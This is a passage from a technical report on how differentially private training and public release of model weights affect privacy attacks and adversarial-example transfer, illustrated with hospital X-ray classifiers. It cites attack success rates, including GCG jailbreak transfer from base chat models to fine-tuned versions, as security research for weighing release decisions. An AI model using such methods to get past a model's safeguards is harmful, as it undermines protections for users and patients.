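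Fine-tuned language models also inherit weaknesses from their base model. *One Leak Away* fine-tuned each of eight published chat models on five sets of general instructions, programming tasks or mathematics. Jailbreaks made with GCG on the published model worked on its fine-tuned versions for 9% to 40% of requests, depending on the model family. GCG attacks made directly on the fine-tuned versions worked for 30% to 70%, so the attacks made on the published model were between a third and just over half as successful. The paper's own method, which also had no access to the fine-tuned versions, worked for 63% to 89%.

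In six of the eight families, GCG attacks made on the target's own base also beat GCG attacks made without knowledge of that base. The exceptions were the smaller Llama 2 model and DeepSeek.

### Whether private fine-tuning keeps a model close to its base

Clipping limits how far the training data can move a model from its base. In each step, the average clipped gradient has length at most C, so the data can move the weights by at most the learning rate times C. Noise also moves the weights, and in the earlier example of a network the size of the Aachen classifier, the noise in one step was about 22 times as long as the largest possible contribution from the data.

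The noise partly cancels over time, so the data's effect on the weights can eventually match the noise's, but only after about 500 steps, or more if the gradients vary in direction. A privately fine-tuned model can therefore end up further from its base than one fine-tuned without privacy, although most of that distance is due to random noise.

That randomness probably offers little protection. In the linear model above, noise in the target does not reduce the average effect of a transfer attack, and a public base has no privacy noise to make it a worse source. If clipping also keeps the shared pattern close to that of the base, private fine-tuning should leave a model at least as exposed to attacks from its base as ordinary fine-tuning does. But deep networks are not linear, and enough noise could distort the features until attacks made on the base no longer work, though the model would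 then probably be inaccurate as well.

DPAdapter modifies the base model so that its outputs change less when noise is added to its weights. At ε = 4, this raised average accuracy after private fine-tuning from 72.92% to 77.09%. More of the base model's adversarial examples might also transfer to the models fine-tuned from it, because those models behave more like it, but the reported experiments measured accuracy and did not test attacks.

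Private training may affect transfer more through the choice of which layers to train. The total noise grows with the number of trained weights, so developers have a reason to freeze most of the base and train only the last layer. Arakelyan and colleagues found such models the easiest to fool with adversarial examples made on related models. To separate the effect of DP-SGD from that of layer choice, researchers could fine-tune the same base with and without DP-SGD, training only the last layer in one pair of models and all weights in the other. They could then attack all four models, at equal accuracy, with examples made on the base.

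## What differential privacy protects when weights are published

Publishing the weights of a differentially private model does not weaken its privacy guarantee. Differential privacy is defined here with the complete set of weights as the output of training, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker can read every weight. An ordinary model has no such guarantee, and its weights can reveal more about the training data than its answers do.

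### Why publication does not weaken the guarantee

Suppose an attacker downloads the weights and runs a program g on them, for example one that tries to reconstruct an X-ray. Let S be the set of results that would harm a patient, and let R be all the weights for which g gives a result in S. The result falls in S exactly when the weights fall in R, so

Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ = exp(ε) · Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

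Researchers call this property post-processing. It also holds if g makes random choices, because the inequality holds for each possible choice and therefore for the average. The argument puts no limit on g, so it covers attacks that need enormous computing power, use outside knowledge about the patient or have yet to be invented. This matters because a hospital cannot recall weights once others have copied them.

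With DP-SGD, the hospital could even publish the weights from every training step at the same ε, since the standard accounting already includes the privacy loss from each noisy update. But post-processing covers only computations that do not use the private records again. Publishing the model's loss on each training X-ray, or using those X-rays to choose the best of several saved versions, causes further privacy loss. The hospital must also keep the random seed secret, because the guarantee depends on noise that an attacker cannot reproduce.

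### Attacks on the training data of ordinary models

Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, in *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, describe the main attacks on training data and explain why published weights make them easier.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. If a hospital trained a model on its cancer patients, confirming that a person's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis and where they were treated. An attacker with the weights can examine the network's internal activations for the record as well as its final output.

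In an extraction attack, the attacker gets a generative model to reproduce its training data, for instance by giving it the start of a text to continue. A model can also reveal training data by accident, as when it completes an innocent sentence with somebody's real social security number.

Model inversion usually targets classifiers. The attacker uses a generator that turns a list of numbers into a realistic image, and adjusts the numbers to maximise the classifier's confidence score for a chosen class. If each class is one person, the resulting image may show that person's face. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) report in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that a separate classifier recognised the right person in up to 97.8% of the reconstructions from an ordinary face classifier.

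Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-Shot Image Classification*, measured how well differential privacy prevents membership inference. They trained only the last layer of a pretrained ResNet-50, using 5,000 CIFAR-100 photographs, 50 from each class. The attacker trained 256 similar classifiers on random selections of photographs and used them to judge whether the target classifier had been trained on a given photograph.

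Differential privacy limits the share of training records that any such attack can identify (the true-positive rate, TPR) at a given rate of false alarms (FPR):

TPR ≤ min{exp(ε_S) · FPR + δ_S, 1 − (1 − δ_S − FPR) / exp(ε_S)}.

Here ε_S and δ_S apply to replacing one record with another. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so ε_S can be as high as 2ε. The last column of the table uses ε_S = 2ε and ignores δ_S.

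| Training | Photographs identified, with 0.1% false alarms | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.4% | none |
| ε = 8 | 4.1% | over 99.9% |
| ε = 4 | 1.6% | over 99.9% |
| ε = 2 | 0.7% | 5.5% |
| ε = 1 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

At ε = 8, private training prevented nine-tenths of the identifications, but the formula rules out hardly any. The evidence for the benefit at that level therefore comes from measurements against one attack, and a better attack could reduce the benefit. The moderate Aachen model, with ε = 7.89, is in this range. Tobaben and colleagues report that the attack came close to the limits they calculated, which are tighter than those in the table.

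The attack used only the classifier's outputs, so someone with the weights could do at least as well. Without differential privacy, the attack identified 84.5% of the photographs when each class had ten and 20.6% when each had 100. This suggests that patients with rare conditions may face a higher risk.

### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* tests extraction on the published weights of Google's 1-billion-parameter language model. The model has a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

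The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences. Each of the 100,000 steps used a batch of about 518,000 sequences, so a given sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a particular batch. This low probability allowed Google to reach ε = 2 with a noise multiplier σ of 0.61, less than half the value in the earlier two-X-ray example.

To test VaultGemma for memorisation, the researchers gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of its training text and compared its continuation with the next 50. They looked for exact matches and for near matches, which differed by up to 10%, and found neither. Every non-private Gemma model they tested had memorised some text.

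A result of zero in a million is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about three in a million, and the researchers tried only one extraction method. The formal guarantee is stronger for a passage that occurs in a single sequence. If a model trained without that sequence would have practically no chance of completing the passage, then training with it has at most about a 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance, or one in nine billion, of producing a model that completes the passage.

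Private training made VaultGemma less capable. It scored 51.8% on the easier part of the ARC science test, about the same as the much older 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 (51.1%) and well below the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size (71.3%). On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3. Many of those facts may appear in only a few training sequences, and DP-SGD limits what the model can learn from each sequence. But Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

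### People with more than one record

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a sequence, not to a person or a document. Google packed short documents into shared sequences and split long ones across several. It also included some documents up to seven times, though it used most sources fewer than three times. Repeated sequences count as separate records under the guarantee.

To bound the effect of a person with k sequences, remove the sequences one at a time. Each removal multiplies the permitted factor by exp(ε) and adds another δ, which the other factors can enlarge. The basic bound for the whole group is

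ε_k = k · ε and δ_k = k · exp((k − 1) · ε) · δ.

| Sequences from one person | ε | Permitted factor, exp(ε) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | 6 | 403 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million | 0.07 |

For a person whose text fills seven sequences, the bound gives ε = 14, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of more than a million. Adding up the seven δ terms exactly lowers δ to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ but leaves ε unchanged. At twelve sequences, roughly the length of a long article, the basic δ exceeds 1 and the bound rules out nothing. The memorisation test suggests that the real leakage may be far smaller, but the published guarantee does not prove it.

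The Aachen X-ray models have the same problem, because each record is one image. For a patient with four training images, the strict model's ε rises from 0.29 to 1.16, which still permits only a factor of 3.2. The moderate model's ε rises from 7.89 to 31.56, which permits a factor of about 50 trillion.

A hospital can make the stated ε apply directly to each patient by treating all of a patient's images as one record and clipping their combined gradient. This leaves fewer records in the dataset, so the same ε usually requires more noise relative to the data.

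Even a guarantee that covers all of one person's records does not protect information about that person in other people's records. If hundreds of articles by different writers repeat the same fact about someone, removing that person's own writing hardly changes what the model learns.

### Public bases and repeated releases

When a public base model trained without differential privacy is then fine-tuned privately, the stated ε covers only the fine-tuning data. *VaultGemma*, citing a 2024 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, warns that private fine-tuning does not erase what the base model memorised, so calling the result "private" can create a false sense of security.

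If anyone can already download the base model, publishing a fine-tuned version adds little risk for the people in the base model's training data, since attackers can examine the base model directly. The risk is much greater if a hospital pretrained its own base model on patient records without differential privacy and never released it. Fine-tuning that model with DP-SGD and publishing the result could expose those records, however small the stated ε, because ε covers only the fine-tuning data.

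Several releases from the same data also weaken the protection. Under the simplest accounting, their ε and δ values add up, as they do in a search for training settings. A hospital that retrains on the same patients each year and publishes five models, each with ε = 2, reaches ε = 10 by this count, which raises the permitted factor from 7.4 to about 22,000. If the hospital also released a single ordinary model trained on the same records, there would be no finite bound.

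Privacy losses add up across institutions too. If two hospitals hold the same patient's X-rays and each publishes a private model, that patient's total ε is the sum of the two models' ε values, even if neither hospital knows about the other's release.

### Neighbouring datasets and neighbouring inputs

Differential privacy compares neighbouring training sets rather than neighbouring inputs, so it does not limit how much a trained model's answer can change, from f(x) to f(x + p), when a perturbation p is added to an input x.

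Neither differential privacy nor robustness to adversarial examples implies the other. A training procedure that ignores the hospital's records and always returns the same public classifier satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0, but the classifier is as easy to fool as it was before. Conversely, if a copy of every patient's X-ray is stored in the unused weights of a very robust classifier, its answers do not change and it remains robust, but anyone who downloads it gets the X-rays.

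If someone plants a single false record in the training set, D becomes a neighbouring dataset, so differential privacy bounds the record's effect on the probability of any outcome. This bound does not protect against an attacker who alters the images sent to the trained model.

### Inversion defences and fragile features

Some defences make model inversion less successful without a proven limit on leakage. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* tested seven of these defences, mainly on face classifiers, and linked lower leakage to weaker robustness. The datasets included FaceScrub, with 530 celebrities, and a subset of CelebA with 1,000 people. The attacker had the classifier's weights and a generator trained on other people's faces. An attack succeeded if a separate classifier recognised the intended person in the reconstruction.

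The researchers measured robustness with AutoAttack. Every model, defended or not, had a robust accuracy of zero at a perturbation limit of γ = 8/255, so they used limits of 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001 instead. Ordinary image files cannot store changes this small, because one brightness step is about 0.004. The results are therefore better evidence about which features the models use than about the practical risk of an attack.

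Three of the defences, MID, BiDO and TL-DMI, aim to reduce how much private information from the images reaches the model. TL-DMI does this by freezing the early layers of a pretrained network and training only the later ones on private data. On a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, it cut the inversion success rate from 88.2% to 19.0%, while robust accuracy at γ = 0.0005 fell from 89.9% to zero. Across 18 models with one of these defences or none, standard and robust accuracy together accounted for about 95% of the variation in inversion success. However, the formula behind that figure has five coefficients fitted to those 18 results, so it may predict new results less well.

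Another experiment tested whether fragile features cause the protection. During training, the researchers perturbed photographs very slightly towards the wrong person and rewarded the classifier for giving that wrong name. This method, which they call AT-AT, resembles the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, with ordinary training added. The researchers used it to train five of their ten networks, and it lowered inversion success from 84% to 6.5%. The likely reason is that the fragile features identify a person but do not look like a face, so a picture that contains them reveals little to a human viewer.

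In October 2026, Smith and colleagues at the same laboratory showed that the standard attack had underestimated leakage. They replaced its loss function and raised its learning rate tenfold, then tested 13 kinds of training, reusing many of the earlier models. The table gives their results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub. NegLS makes the classifier overconfident, which disrupts the attack's gradients, and Trap-MID plants patterns that the attack tends to find instead of faces.

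| Training | Inversion success, standard attack | Inversion success, best of three attacks | Robust accuracy, γ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 96.9% | 85.3% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 84.1% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% | 77.0% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 0.0% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 78.4% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 0.0% |
| AT-AT | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% |

NegLS seemed to offer strong protection without making the model much more fragile, but most of that protection disappeared when the attack changed. Gradient masking can mislead evaluators in the same way.

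Smith and colleagues then fitted the relationship between robustness and leakage on 16 models and used it to predict the leakage of 32 others that were trained differently. With the standard attack and scoring, the predictions accounted for 60% of the variation in leakage. Using the stronger attacks alone raised this to 66%. Scoring the original reconstructions with an adversarially trained face classifier raised it to 70%, so the scoring method mattered at least as much as the attack. Making both changes raised it to 74%.

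Trap-MID is an exception. It was as fragile as TL-DMI at γ = 0.0005, but the best attack succeeded almost twice as often against it, so fragility alone does not protect the training data. The results better fit the weaker claim that accurate models which resist inversion tend to be fragile.

### Why the trade-off may not apply to DP-SGD

Neither study tested a model trained with DP-SGD, and resistance to inversion is different from differential privacy. Inversion recovers what the training images of a class have in common, while differential privacy limits the influence of individual records. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* describes an experiment in which researchers assigned random names to the training photographs and trained a ResNet-152 until it gave the assigned name for 99.6% of them. Inversion failed because the photographs under each name had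 no face in common. Yet membership inference would be easy for anyone who knew the assigned names, since the network would rarely give the matching name for a photograph it had not seen.

The protection also depends on what counts as a record. The CelebA classifiers were trained on about 22 photographs of each person. With ε = 2 for each photograph, the basic group bound for one person is about ε = 44, so even a valid guarantee would not rule out recovering that person's face. In a chest X-ray classifier, a class is a finding shared by many patients, so inverting the class for an enlarged heart would more likely produce a typical enlarged heart than one patient's X-ray.

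DP-SGD's privacy guarantee does not reduce robustness by a fixed amount, since Bu and Zhang's private models differed widely in robustness at the same ε. The guarantee holds whatever attack is used and whether the model relies on robust or non-robust features.

The trade-off could still affect private models through the choice of which layers to train. TL-DMI freezes the early layers of a pretrained network, and developers who use DP-SGD also often freeze most of the pretrained network to limit the total noise. Their models might become harder to invert and easier to fool for the same reason as TL-DMI's models, regardless of the noise. Researchers could check this by running the inversion attacks on face classifiers trained at the same ε with different learning rates and numbers of frozen layers.

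## What an attacker of inputs gains from published weights

A hospital that publishes a differentially private classifier keeps its privacy guarantee, but the weights can still help someone who wants to make classifiers misread images. The argument against publishing on these grounds has four premises:

1. Publication gives attackers white-box access to the released classifier.
2. Adversarial examples made on it also fool similar classifiers whose owners withhold the weights.
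3. Attackers did not already have an equally good source model.
4. Fooling these classifiers does real harm.

### White-box access to the released classifier

Anyone who downloads the weights can compute the classifier's gradients, so every release gives attackers white-box access. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that attackers can then perfect an adversarial example on their own computers before they use it. Attacks without the weights are possible but harder.

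Publishing a model's weights helps attackers much less if the model already runs on devices that other people control, where publication mainly saves attackers some effort. A hospital that installs its classifier on portable X-ray machines or patients' phones gives a copy to everyone who controls such a device. Encryption makes the file harder to copy, but the device has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Even without extracting the weights, a device's owner can test unlimited images on it without anyone noticing.

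In *SoK*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) compiled published attack results and grouped them by what the attacker knew. The table gives the error rates of two ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

| What the attacker has | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | about 24% | about 30% |
| Other models trained on the same photographs | 87.3% and 95.6% (two attacks) | 87.5% |
| The target's predicted class | 99.4% | 99.6% |
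| The target's score for every class | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| The target's weights | 97.1% and 98.6% (two attacks) | 99.0% |

Going by these figures, keeping the weights secret hardly protects an ordinary classifier. But the attacks used different norms and perturbation sizes, so small differences between rows mean little. The compilation also gives no query counts. Another transfer attack had a success rate of 19.1% on VGG-16, which is below the classifier's error rate on unaltered photographs, so the original paper probably counted successes differently.

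Keeping weights secret protects robust classifiers more. In the compiled results for CIFAR-10, a transfer attack raised the error rate of a model with standard adversarial training only from 12.9% to 21.6%, while a white-box attack raised the average for a dozen other robust models from 12.5% to 42.1%. The transfer attack's average over five defended models, including this one, was 42.5% (the paper misprints it as 47.5%). That average seems to show no benefit from secrecy, but the other four models had a weaker defence, which trains a model on adversarial examples made on other models.

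ImageNet results show a similar gap. A white-box attack raised the error rates of three robust models from Salman and colleagues by 27 to 29 percentage points. When Djilani and colleagues ran the transfer attack LGV against a robust model from Salman's group, it changed only 2.17% of the model's answers. A hospital therefore loses more protection by publishing the weights of a robust classifier than by publishing those of an ordinary one.

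### Transfer to similar withheld classifiers

Measured transfer rates vary too much to assume that adversarial examples made on the released classifier will reliably fool the second hospital's. The high transfer rates in the ImageNet table all came from attacks whose source models were trained on the target's own training data. On CIFAR-10, an attack without such data reached an error rate of 47.2%, while one with it reached 92.6%. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that access to the training data seems critical. The comparison is weak, because the attack without the data used a different method and was tested on only one target, which was custom-built. But the second hospital's X-rays are normally as secret as its weights, so its classifier may be harder to fool than the ImageNet models.

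Attacks on tabular data can fail to transfer even when they almost always fool the source model. In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024), attacks on the Hate dataset fooled the source models in 98.9% of cases but the targets in less than 12% when the attack altered randomly chosen features. Query attacks had consistently high success rates on both that dataset and intensive-care records.

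Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found in *BlackboxBench* that adversarial examples transfer better between models trained with the same strategy. It is unclear whether this makes a privately trained classifier a worse source of adversarial examples against an ordinary one. In the digit experiments of Boenisch and colleagues, whether it was a worse source depended on the clipping norm.

### What attackers could do before the release

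An attacker who wants to fool the second hospital's classifier already has other source models. Perturbations made from ordinary photographs can fool chest X-ray classifiers, and if the second hospital built its classifier on a public base, the attacker can use that base. The source and target models don't need to have any classes in common. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) studied targeted attacks in this setting and combined them with queries to make them more reliable.

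If outsiders can submit images to the classifier, they may not need a source model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) reports in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Some use the target's scores, and others use only its predicted class. *Back in Black* (2021) compared published attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that a query attack that uses only the predicted class succeeded 99.8% of the time, against 74% for a transfer-type attack, though the attacks' assumptions differed somewhat.

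The gap is much larger when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. In the ImageNet experiments of *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), no single source model achieved a targeted transfer rate above 0.2%, while query attacks that estimate gradients succeeded almost every time. Later transfer attacks do better, but query access may still help such an attacker more than a published classifier would.

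Attackers can also use queries to train a substitute model that imitates the target, as Papernot and colleagues did against classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. NIST describes their queries as score-based, although those experiments needed only the predicted classes. Researchers later used the same idea to evade Proofpoint's email security system.

Training a substitute model takes many queries to the target, and according to *Hybrid Batch Attacks* it has had limited success against complex targets. A published classifier can serve as the source model without these queries, so it helps an attacker who would otherwise have to train a substitute, provided it resembles the target closely enough.

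### Fewer queries with a source model

A source model also makes query attacks cheaper. Suppose an attacker can see the target's scores and wants to estimate its gradient at one image. They change the image slightly in a random direction, note how the score changes, and repeat this for many directions. After q queries, the estimate has a cosine similarity with the true gradient of about

√(q/d),

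where d is the number of pixels and q is much smaller than d. For an X-ray of 512 × 512 pixels, 100 queries give a similarity of only 0.02. A source model whose gradients have an alignment R with the target's therefore provides as good a direction as about R² · d queries. With R = 0.1, that is about 2,600 queries. Practical attacks need fewer than this formula implies, because they can change whole groups of pixels together.

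Combining a transfer attack with queries to the target has worked well in experiments. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* started with ten steps of a transfer attack and then allowed up to 5,000 queries. The combined attack needed far fewer queries than a pure query attack and improved quickly within the first 1,000. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020), 100 queries raised the targeted success rate of the paper's own transfer attack by more than ten percentage points, and 2,000 queries raised the average above 90%. Zheng and colleagues also found that using a source model made query attacks based on the target's scores more efficient.

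The effect of publication therefore depends on who can query the second hospital's classifier. If the classifier accepts images only from the hospital's own scanners, a better source model raises the attacker's chance of success. If anyone can submit images, the attacker could probably succeed without the published weights, but with them needs fewer queries and is less likely to attract attention.

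### The added risk in the hospital example

Suppose the second hospital does not let outsiders submit images. In this invented example, attacks made on existing public models fool its classifier on 30% of X-rays, and attacks made on the newly published model fool it on 45%. The release raises the attackers' success rate by 15 percentage points, because they would have succeeded on 30% without it.

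| Target (all rates invented) | Before release | After release | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second hospital's classifier | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Second hospital's classifier, if attacks from the released one work on only 20% | 30% | 30% | none |
| Second hospital's classifier, if outsiders can query it freely | 98% | 98% | none, but fewer queries |
| Publisher's own deployed copy | 30% | 99% | 69 points |

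The increase is largest for the publisher's own copy, because attackers can now use white-box attacks on it instead of transfer attacks. The same applies to every other organisation that downloads the classifier and uses it unchanged. The second row shows that a release need not make other hospitals less safe, since attackers can ignore the published classifier if it is a worse source than the existing models.

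The 15-point difference applies when the attacker gets one attempt per X-ray. An attacker who can try twice can use both kinds of source model. If both work on only 15 of every 100 X-rays, at least one works on 30 + 45 − 15 = 60. A fair comparison would also allow two attempts before the release, for example with two different public models.

The harm depends on the number of attacks too. With N attempts a year, success rates p₀ before and p₁ after the release, and an average harm h per success, the release adds

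(N₁ · p₁ − N₀ · p₀) · h.

At 20 attempts a year, successes rise from 6 to 9. If the release also makes attacks easier to prepare and attempts double, successes rise to 18. Transfer experiments do not measure changes in the number of attempts, so a small increase in the transfer rate does not prove that the added harm is small.

Average success rates can also obscure which patients are at risk. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (2023) criticises evaluations that report only success rates and numbers of queries, because success varies between examples and tasks. An attacker who needs one particular X-ray misread may have a much lower or higher chance than 45%, while one who can choose among many images can pick the easiest to attack.

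Later releases usually add less. If a third hospital publishes a classifier, and adversarial examples made with it fool the second hospital's classifier on 47% of X-rays, the risk rises by only two percentage points. So a hospital that expects others to publish similar classifiers soon is responsible mainly for the risk until they do.

### How much harm fooled classifiers cause

Evidence from real attacks suggests that criminals usually use simpler methods than computing gradients. NIST reports that the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020. The people behind them wore masks, made deepfakes or showed pictures of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. US prosecutors later described a $2.5 million fraud scheme in which a man got fake driving licences past ID.me using wigs.

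NIST also describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing websites. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of optimising perturbations. But this sample could not show how common optimised attacks are, because it excluded any attack that made the detector confidently wrong.

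An altered X-ray of a healthy lung is often a poor tool for insurance fraud. A radiologist will still see a healthy lung, and the disagreement with the classifier may expose the fraud. Someone who can alter the file could instead submit a sick patient's X-ray, which would convince both the radiologist and the classifier. A perturbation becomes more useful if no person checks the image, or if the insurer compares it with earlier X-rays of the same patient.

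The argument for withholding weights is stronger for content filters, such as the systems Hintersdorf and colleagues mention that detect child sexual abuse material or deepfakes. Someone who wants to distribute a particular forbidden image cannot replace it with a different one, so they need a small perturbation that gets it past the filter. The same transfer rate can therefore justify withholding a content filter but not a classifier that assists radiologists.

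### Official requirements on adversarial examples

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, providers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The article lists attacks on confidentiality separately, so a guarantee of differential privacy would not satisfy the requirement on adversarial examples.

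Article 15 sets no perturbation size, test attack or minimum robust accuracy. It requires measures suited to the circumstances and risks, and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. Publishing the weights of a similar model would presumably count as a relevant circumstance, but the article does not mention transfer or forbid publication.

It also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns data that differ from the training data. An X-ray classifier could therefore handle images from an unfamiliar scanner well but still lack adequate protection against deliberate attacks.

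These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk products covered by other EU safety laws. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but providers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

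The August 2028 date applies to most medical software. According to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*, an AI system that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess its conformity. A diagnostic X-ray classifier would probably qualify. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry association MedTech Europe reported that it had wanted medical technologies to follow only their own sector's rules, but that the political agreement of May 2026 kept them under the high-risk requirements.

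That could still change. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a separate Commission proposal would move medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly. The 2026 regulation also lets the Commission limit particular requirements where the law for a product already gives equivalent protection.

NIST's taxonomy, a non-binding reference work, describes transfer as a way to attack a model without its weights. It attributes transfer partly to overlap between models' decision boundaries. It sets no threshold at which a model becomes too risky to publish.

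### The case for release

Outside researchers can test a published classifier much more thoroughly than one they can only query. Such tests often reveal weaknesses the developers missed. NIST mentions that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences with attacks designed for each one. The weights are especially useful for testing privately trained models, because DP-SGD can mask gradients. A researcher with the weights can see that the gradients are zero and choose another attack.

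Attackers can find the same weaknesses, and the hospital cannot repair copies that others have already downloaded. It could instead give the weights to selected researchers under a confidentiality agreement. This would provide much of the benefit of outside testing without helping every attacker, but fewer people could check the results.

Replication is a stronger reason to publish, because the evidence on transfer to and from private models still comes from small networks that classify digits. If hospitals published X-ray classifiers with the same ε but different clipping norms and learning rates, other researchers could find out which settings make a private model a good source for attacks. They could run the tests on public X-rays, so the Aachen hospital could keep its own X-ray data secret.

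Publication also helps potential victims prepare. The second hospital can download the released classifier, make adversarial examples on it and measure how many fool its own. If 45% do, it can add those examples to its training data with the correct labels. PubDef, a defence against transfer attacks from public models, builds on the same idea. The hospital cannot prepare this way for attacks from a source model it has never seen, such as one that criminals have trained or stolen.

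The publisher could run the same kind of test before the release, using other hospitals' withheld classifiers as targets, with those hospitals' consent. Developers rarely do this. Djilani and colleagues examined the 20 highest-ranked defences on the ImageNet leaderboard of RobustBench, a public comparison of robust models, and found that none of the developers had explored how their defence's design might help attackers fool other models.

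## Ways to make a published private model harder to attack

Adversarial training teaches a model to classify perturbed images correctly. It has a better record against white-box attacks than other defences, so it suits a classifier whose weights will be public. A hospital can combine it with DP-SGD, but DP-SGD must then limit the influence of the perturbed copies as well as the original X-rays, because each copy contains almost everything in the patient's X-ray.

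### Adversarial training with DP-SGD

Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, treat an image and its perturbed copies as a single record. In the hospital's case, a training step would work like this:

1. Copy. For every X-ray in the batch, the algorithm makes K perturbed copies, either by attacking the current model or by adding random noise.
2. Average. It computes the gradient for the original and for each copy, and averages these K + 1 gradients.
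3. Clip. If the average is longer than C, the algorithm shortens it to C.
4. Add noise and move the weights, as in ordinary DP-SGD.

One X-ray can still shift the sum by at most C, so ε is the same as without the copies. This bound relies on averaging each X-ray's gradients before clipping. Suppose K = 3 and σ = 1.3. If the algorithm clipped the four gradients separately and added them up, one X-ray could shift the sum by 4C. The effective noise multiplier would then be 1.3/4 = 0.325, and an accountant that still assumed 1.3 would report a much smaller ε than the true one.

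Each copy must also depend only on its own X-ray and the current weights. If the hospital blended two patients' images, or computed one perturbation from the whole batch, a single patient could affect several clipped gradients, and the privacy guarantee would no longer hold as stated.

The main drawback of training on perturbed copies is computing time. Making one copy with ten steps of PGD takes ten gradient computations per X-ray, and training on the original and the copy takes two more, so each X-ray needs twelve instead of one. DP-SGD is already slow because it needs a separate gradient for each record, and Cresswell warns that perturbed copies drastically increase both time and memory. Copies with random noise take much less computation. Tuning C and the learning rate takes even less, and in some of Bu and Zhang's tests it made private models about as robust as an adversarially trained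 network.

*Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2020) protects the images earlier in the process, by adding noise to the training images and making adversarial examples only from the noisy versions. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, making these examples reveals nothing more about the original images. The algorithm computes the perturbation from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, which is also private. The method requires an additional network, an autoencoder, which Wu and colleagues consider an unnecessary complication.

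### Membership leakage from robust models

Without differential privacy, adversarial training can make membership inference easier. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences and found that all of them increased the risk of membership inference. Three of the defences train the model on adversarial examples, and the other three train it to minimise a proven upper bound on its loss under attack.

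The attacker's advantage is twice the amount by which the attack's accuracy exceeds 50%, so it is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Compared with undefended models, robust models increased this advantage by a factor of up to 4.5 on a set of face photographs, 2 on Fashion-MNIST and 3.5 on CIFAR-10. For example, if an attack on an undefended model were right 55% of the time, 4.5 times the advantage would make it right 72.5% of the time.

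Robust training teaches a model to give the same answer throughout a small region around every training image, which gives each image more influence on the model. The model may be less stable around new images. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier scored 99% on its training images and 87% on test images, while an ordinary one scored 100% and 95%. The larger gap helps an attacker tell which images were used for training. Song and colleagues improved this attack further by using the model's predictions on perturbed versions of an image.

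Later results are mostly consistent with this. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites papers from 2020 and 2025 that also link adversarial training to privacy risk. In model inversion experiments, Smith and colleagues found a similar trade-off for a different kind of leakage.

None of the six defences used differential privacy. If a model were trained with DP-SGD and the copies were clipped correctly, the limit set by ε would still hold, but actual leakage could increase within that limit. This matters most at values such as ε = 8, where the guarantee rules out very little.

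### Certificates from randomised smoothing

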